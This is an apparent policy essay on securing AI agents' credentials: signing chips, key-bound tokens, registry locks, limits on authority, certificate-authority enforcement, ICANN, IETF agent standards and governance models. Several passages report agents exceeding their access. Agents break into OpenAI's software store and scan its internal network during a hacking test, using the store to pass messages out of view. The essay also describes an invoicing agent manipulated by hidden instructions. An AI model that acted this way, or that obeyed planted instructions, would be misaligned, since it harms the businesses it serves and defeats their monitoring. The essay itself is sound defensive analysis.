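Many security measures rely on a person to notice a warning and react. An invoicing agent may run all weekend with nobody on duty, so it matters what each defence does when no one responds.

| Defence | What it prevents | How an attacker could get around it | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound key | Copying the key | Use the key from inside the machine | The protection continues |
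| Token tied to a key | Using a copied token by itself | Steal the key as well | The protection continues |
| Registry lock | Redirecting a domain with stolen registrar credentials | Break into the registry or the company that hosts the DNS records | The change doesn't go through |
| Delay and notice before recovery | A quick, secret takeover | Wait until the delay ends | The attacker gets the account |
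| Limits on authority | Large losses by any route | Stay within the limits | The protection continues |
| Alerts on unusual use | Nothing without a response | Act before someone responds | The misuse continues |

A hardware-bound key stays inside a security chip, which signs data on request. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's server can use the chip to sign invoices, but loses that ability once the supplier shuts them out. At OpenAI, such a chip might not have stopped the agents that first broke into the software store, but those agents would have had no signing key to leave behind for the agents of 19 July. Agents that run in the cloud often have no chip of their own, so the platform would have to provide a signing service. That service should use a separate key for each agent, because a shared key would bring back the problem of the shared login.

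A token tied to a key contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. With each request, the agent must send a fresh signature from the matching private key, which the receiving service checks against the fingerprint. If Drift's tokens had been tied to keys, someone who copied only the stored tokens could not have used them from another computer. This method suits agents well because software can easily sign thousands of requests. Its main limit is that every service the agent uses has to check the signature. Salesforce could require signatures from Drift, but that wouldn't protect Drift's tokens for other companies' services.

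A registry lock blocks changes to a domain's most important settings until somebody confirms the request through a separate channel. Adamitis and colleagues recommend it, and Netnod admitted that it had not locked all its domains before the attack. The lock covers the settings that the registry holds, such as which servers answer for the domain, but not the individual records on those servers. The supplier could therefore still publish a new record each time its agent changed version, but it would also need to protect its account with the company that runs the servers. A lock takes little staff time because the settings at the registry rarely change, and it is probably the first thing a company should buy before it puts agents under its main domain.

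Recovery delays work badly for unattended agents. A service may notify the holder and wait three days for an objection before replacing an account's credentials. If nobody reads the notice, a thief who requested the replacement only has to wait. The 72-hour window in which a did:plc holder can reverse a change has the same weakness.

Instead, if somebody claims that the supplier has lost its key, the agent's own software could send an objection signed with that key. The service shouldn't simply cancel the recovery in response, because a thief with a copy of the key could send the same objection when the supplier tries to regain control. It would be safer to freeze large payments and changes to bank details until a person the supplier named in advance settles the matter. If no one replies, the freeze should stay in place.

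Limits on authority are the only defence in the table that helps much against a manipulated agent. The chip would sign the false invoice, and the token would work, because the genuine agent is making the request. Two limits would help even if nobody spotted the hidden instructions. The supplier could keep its bank details in a system that the invoicing agent can read but not change, and the payer could send money only to the account it already has on file, whatever account the invoice lists.

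Limits would have reduced the damage at Drift too. In one query, the attacker requested up to 10,000 customer support cases. If a company had limited its chat agent to reading 200 records a day, the attacker could have taken at most 2,200 in the 11 days from 8 to 18 August. But a legitimate agent could reach the limit during a busy week and stop working, so a company would need to base the limit on the agent's actual use.

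Having a person available doesn't guarantee a good response to an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and learned that agents were using the software store to pass messages, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face's intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

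An alert about an unattended agent should therefore trigger an automatic restriction. If the invoicing agent connects from a new network or asks a customer to use a new bank account, the platform could block payments and account changes but let the agent keep answering routine questions. Attackers could deliberately set off such alerts to disrupt a competitor. Delaying a $50,000 invoice until Monday is a reasonable tradeoff, but an agent that orders medicine for a hospital would need a person on call.

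## Who makes issuers follow the rules

The supplier can lock its domain and guard its keys, but it can't stop a careless issuer from giving a fraudster a credential in the supplier's name. Somebody has to be able to punish the issuer. For web certificates, browser makers do this by removing a CA from the list of authorities their browsers trust. Visitors to websites that use the CA's certificates then see a warning instead of the site, so the CA's customers buy their certificates elsewhere.

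### Symantec and Entrust

In early 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid web certificates. After Google found the unrequested google.com certificate in the logs that September, it ordered Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service, searched those logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued, including some for example.com. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of four partners checking applicants on Symantec's behalf.

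Google said in March 2017 that the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this misleading and said it had found 127 bad ones. Google's figure also included certificates that nobody had shown to be false, since nobody could rely on the partners' checks.

Google and Symantec argued for months before Google settled on a phased removal:

1. From December 2017, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if another CA's systems had issued them. DigiCert took on this work after it bought the business for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in itself.
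2. In April 2018, Chrome 66 rejected certificates from before June 2016, most of which Symantec had not had to log.
3. In October 2018, Chrome 70 rejected everything else from Symantec's old systems.

Website owners had about a year's notice, and DigiCert offered free replacements. Even so, Mozilla postponed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates.

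Entrust lost browsers' trust in 2024 over faults that look trivial. More than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Entrust kept issuing them after learning of the fault, then missed the deadline to revoke them. Mozilla asked for a full explanation in May. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple later did the same.

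This removal was much easier on customers. Chrome continued to accept any Entrust certificate with a log timestamp from 11 November 2024 or earlier, so website owners didn't need to do anything until their next renewal. The last of the old certificates would have expired by mid-December 2025. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

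Chrome relied on the log's timestamp because a CA can write any date in a certificate. WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get around an earlier deadline, and browsers stopped trusting it in 2016.

The same method would work faster for agents. If an issuer's credentials last one hour, verifiers could refuse new ones at noon and the old ones would expire by one o'clock. But the issuer's customers would have only that hour to switch. A company that depends on short-lived credentials therefore needs an account with a second issuer before verifiers start refusing the first one's credentials.

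### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

CAs and browser makers write the common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but the forum can't remove a CA from any browser. Auditors examine each CA, normally once a year, and report whether it followed the rules. Each browser maker or operating-system company runs a root programme, which decides which CAs its software trusts.

Browser makers can impose a rule on certificate authorities (CAs) even after CAs have voted it down. In 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but most CAs voted against, and the proposal failed. A few months later, Apple announced that from September 2020 its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. CAs complied because few customers would pay for a certificate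 that didn't work on an iPhone.

Audits have a weaker record. DigiNotar passed its yearly audits before the break-in. Symantec's partners had auditors too, and Symantec later decided to stop accepting audits from the firm that had examined CrossCert. DigiCert's missing underscore went uncorrected for almost five years. A CA chooses and pays its own auditor, who tests a sample of its work against its written procedures. Outsiders who read the logs can check every certificate and don't depend on the CA for their income.

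Audits still cover things that a log can't show, such as who can enter the room where a CA keeps its signing keys. A registry of agents' owners would need similar audits, because outsiders couldn't check the private documents behind its records.

Free, automated certificates from Let's Encrypt also contributed to the improvement. But browser makers forced two changes that persuasion probably would not have achieved. The logs became nearly complete because Chrome and Safari rejected certificates without log timestamps, and Symantec gave up its old systems because it could not sell certificates that Chrome refused.

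Browser makers have limited power and conflicts of interest. Root programmes can disagree, as Microsoft's did with the others over Fina. Google has run its own CA since 2017, so it can exclude a competitor. An EU regulation from 2024 requires browsers to recognise a class of certificates from CAs that European governments supervise. Browser makers may take precautions against a dangerous certificate, but they must explain them to the authorities. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that the regulation could prevent the quick removal of a bad CA.

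### Why domain names have a weaker enforcer

ICANN's power comes from its contracts. If a registrar breaks its agreement, ICANN can send a breach notice, suspend the registrar's right to sell new names and finally end its accreditation. It then moves the registrar's customers to another company, and their domains keep working. This is less disruptive than removing a CA, whose customers have to replace their certificates themselves.

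Registrars had few contractual duties on fraud until April 2024, when new terms required registrars and registries to act on well-documented phishing and malware. ICANN sent the company that runs .top a breach notice that July, partly because it had not dealt properly with phishing reports. But no outsider can punish a registrar the way Chrome punished Symantec when it stopped trusting the company's certificates. Software that blocked every .top address would also block honest businesses, which could not fix this by switching registrars.

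A company with a trademark can also challenge a look-alike domain through ICANN's dispute procedure. It has to prove that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A case usually takes about two months. If the company wins, it can have the domain cancelled or transferred but receives no money, so the procedure wouldn't recover the payer's $50,000.

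Many of these rules don't apply to national domains. Germany's .de and Britain's .uk have their own rules, and ICANN can't discipline their registrars under its standard contracts. This affects AI companies more than most, because the popular .ai domain belongs to Anguilla. A payer that requires agents to have a domain would therefore accept names under dozens of different enforcement systems.

### The end of third-level .name domains

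ICANN can also approve changes that take names away from people who did nothing wrong. When .name opened in 2001, a customer could register a full name such as kevin.murphy.name, while the registry kept murphy.name for itself. This let unrelated people called Murphy each have a domain under murphy.name.

Murphy (2026) reports in *"Time to lawyer up…" Anger grows over Verisign's .name bloodbath* that Verisign, which now runs .name, plans to delete about 22,000 third-level domains, nearly a quarter of all .name registrations. Holders can't pay to keep them. Verisign may offer the surnames in these domains to new buyers as early as February 2027. It says the change will simplify the system and that most of the names are unused. Some holders suspect it wants to auction the surnames.

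ICANN had approved the plan by July 2026, and registrars seem to have started telling customers around 28 August. By 22 September, ICANN had received four formal requests to reverse the decision:

- Doytchin Spiridonov, of a Bulgarian registrar, would lose three domains that he still uses.
- Patrik Fältström has held stupid.domain.name since August 2001. He is head of security at Netnod, the DNS provider that attackers hijacked in 2018. He accepts an end to new registrations but objects to the deletion of existing ones, and points out that he can't save his by changing registrar.
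- Neil Fraser, a software developer, filed for himself and nine others. He has used his email address for 25 years and says that a new holder could recreate it and get into his bank and tax accounts.
- Troy Rollo, a lawyer, has tried to change the email address on accounts he opened since 2002 and found it almost impossible.

ICANN's ombuds concluded that the plan did not raise a significant security or competition problem. The board had not made the final decision when Murphy wrote in September, but he notes that such requests almost never succeed.

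The security objection is serious because the effect on email accounts would be the same as when a domain lapses, even though these holders would have paid every bill. Verisign could avoid most of the danger by no longer selling new third-level names and letting the existing ones continue until their holders gave them up.

A supplier whose agent is at invoices.hostingfirm.example is in the same position as a third-level .name holder. It can use the name only while the hosting firm keeps the domain and continues the service. If the supplier puts the agent under its own domain, it doesn't depend on the host for the name, but it still relies on the registry's contract with ICANN.

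### Who could refuse an issuer of agent credentials

A payer can reject any issuer, but an issuer with thousands of customers won't change its practices because one payer left. Browser makers got certificate issuers to follow rules because each browser maker decided which issuers to trust for hundreds of millions of people. Five groups might have similar influence over the issuers of agent identities.

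| Who | What it could refuse | Why it might use the power badly |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Access to a model for agents with credentials from a bad issuer | They run their own agents and would have to judge themselves |
| Agent platforms | Any credential that the agents they run receive | They may prefer issuers and merchants in their own marketplace |
| Payment networks | Payments to or from an agent | They earn fees on payments and compete with other ways to pay |
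| Cloud and network companies | Traffic to the websites and servers they handle | Some sell identities, wallets and filtering to the same customers |
| Governments | Business within their territory | They may favour national companies or exclude critics |

Model developers would have limited power over issuers, because companies can run open models on their own machines and ignore a developer's list of trusted issuers. Developers would also have a conflict of interest that would be hard to manage. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to penalise an issuer that vouched for OpenAI's own agents.

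Agent platforms are the closest equivalent to browsers. The software that runs the payer's agent processes every credential the agent receives, and it operates on behalf of the payer, who would lose the money if a payment went wrong. But a platform may take a commission from merchants, whereas browsers don't charge websites to display them. If a platform also issues credentials, someone else should judge complaints about those credentials.

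For payments, card networks have a better incentive. They already set security rules for merchants through the merchants' banks and can fine those who break them. They can't help with a transfer between two bank accounts, which is how the payer in the wire case would normally send $50,000. The payer's bank would have to set the conditions for such a transfer.

Among network companies, Cloudflare could reduce the conflict that Nemethi criticised by accepting lists from other organisations and publishing the evidence behind its refusals.

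Governments can impose rules that companies would never agree on themselves. In China, people must verify their identity with official documents to register a domain. Murphy reported in August 2022 that Verisign had asked ICANN to let it refuse .com and .net registrations that came through registrars licensed in China and lacked a government-approved code. It also asked for the right to suspend existing domains whose holders couldn't supply a code. A registry of agents could use the same powers to enforce a court order against a fraudster or a government order against a journalist.

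I doubt any single group could make issuers follow the rules. On the web, several browser root programmes used overlapping rules and usually reached the same decision. Agent platforms and payment networks could do the same if they publicly shared reports about issuers.

### What the IETF decided in 2026

New work at the IETF often begins with a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether to form a working group. The IETF held five of these sessions in Vienna in July, and three were about agents (IETF, 2026). One, on gateways between agents, was meant only to explore the problem.

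The DAWN session on 21 July, about how agents find each other, ended without a decision. Participants disagreed about almost every part of the plan, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to start with searches inside single organisations and exclude internet-wide searches as unsolvable. Eric Rescorla called it "comically premature" to ask whether to use DNS. Steven Mih asked the group to consider agents without domain names, so that their owners would not become second-class citizens. Several speakers objected that the plan left out trust, since an agent that searches the internet will find malicious agents too.

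The IETF nevertheless formed the group in the autumn. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows an approved charter and an active working group as of 22 October. The group aims to let software discover public information about AI agents and other resources before dealing with them. The IETF's voting record shows that Roman Danyliw, a member of its steering group, blocked an earlier draft of the charter on 31 August over its scope. He asked what limit the draft set, since it covered searches "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations".

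A session on communication between agents, agentproto, had a clearer show of hands on 23 July. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which are a draft, the results included:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 |
| Should it form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
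| Would you write or review documents? | 137 | 17 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

These counts were not binding, and the chairs sent the charter back to the mailing list. The last two rows are worrying because more than three times as many people offered to work on the documents as to build anything from them.

At the session, Naveed Ihsanullah said that the credentials under discussion identify running software but not a lasting owner, so an audit might not show who was responsible. Pamela Dingle said that a session between agents is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if an agent has disappeared.

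The AUDIT proposal, for records that show which agent did what on whose authority, took longer to get a session. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session, and the IETF declined on 6 July. It then gave the proposal a session at its November meeting in San Francisco, with half an hour scheduled for discussing the scope and charter and ten minutes for putting questions to the room. The design by Kühlewind and Birkholz, still an individual draft in September, would let a company store its own agents' records, although they acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company than an outside store would.

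Work on workload identity was further along. In July, the IETF's WIMSE group hoped to finish its draft on credentials before the November meeting. Flanagan reports that at that meeting, WIMSE and the OAuth group were still discussing the basic question of whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

None of these groups would police issuers, and standards bodies seldom do. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of an IETF group that is developing a way for publishers to tell AI companies how they may use the publishers' content. The group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them.

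Agent Name Service (ANS) has the same gap. Its home page describes a technical steering committee that guides the project and settles disputed decisions, and separate teams that maintain the code, but it doesn't give either the job of admitting or expelling registration authorities. Since any organisation may run such an authority, a careless one could keep operating until enough verifiers stopped accepting it.

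### What the law requires

The best-known laws on AI disclosure protect people who might mistake software for a person. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. California's bot law forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial nature in order to sell something or influence a vote. Neither law requires an agent to carry an identifier that can be traced to its owner. They also do little to protect the payer in the wire case, where one agent sends the invoice to another and no person reads it.

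A law on agent identifiers would need to specify which agents it covers, who may issue identifiers and who can remove an issuer. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards as part of the infrastructure still missing for controlling agents, but their report for the Australian government makes no policy recommendations. A government could start smaller by requiring identifiers for the agents it buys, which would give issuers a large customer they could lose.

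### Open federation or a few strict gatekeepers

In an open federation, many organisations issue credentials under shared rules, and each verifier chooses whom to trust. Its supporters can point to the .name case, in which one company's plan and one body's approval put 22,000 names at risk. A mistake by one federation member would affect fewer people, and an agent refused by that member could go to another. No one yet knows which design will work best, so a gatekeeper that chose now might exclude a better one.

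A federation's weakness is that its members have reasons to tolerate each other's faults. Reid and colleagues trace new failures in federations to these conflicting incentives. A hosting firm that earns money from a careless issuer's customers will be reluctant to vote to expel that issuer.

Strict gatekeepers can act without that vote. Murphy gives the example of Verisign, which began offering registrars a one-time password for its website in 2009. More than a decade later, only about 200 of 2,446 registrars used it. Verisign then made it compulsory, with 30 days' notice. A federation that relied on voluntary adoption might have waited another decade. But Verisign is also behind the .name plan, and in both cases the registrars and registrants had no other registry to go to.

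Agents would probably be better served by many issuers and a handful of independent organisations that can refuse to accept an issuer's credentials. These organisations should publish their evidence, accept older credentials until a fixed date, and let the issuer appeal to someone who doesn't sell credentials. Symantec and Entrust could at least argue their case in public before the browsers acted. The .name holders had a formal appeal, but it came after ICANN's approval and had little chance of success.

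A trial could compare the two models. Several agent platforms and payment networks would agree to use test issuers. Some of these issuers would break the rules at times the participants didn't know, and others would follow the rules but face false accusations. In one half of the trial, each participant would decide for itself which issuers to accept, and in the other, a small panel would decide for everyone. The organisers would measure how long bad issuers kept working, how many honest ones lost access, and how long it took to restore them.

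If the separate participants refused most bad issuers within a few days, there would be little reason to give a panel so much power. If bad issuers were still accepted months later, the case for gatekeepers would be strong, provided that honest issuers could quickly reverse a wrongful refusal. The trial should include one issuer that serves about a third of the agents, as Symantec once did for websites, because participants will find it much harder to refuse an issuer that so many agents depend on.
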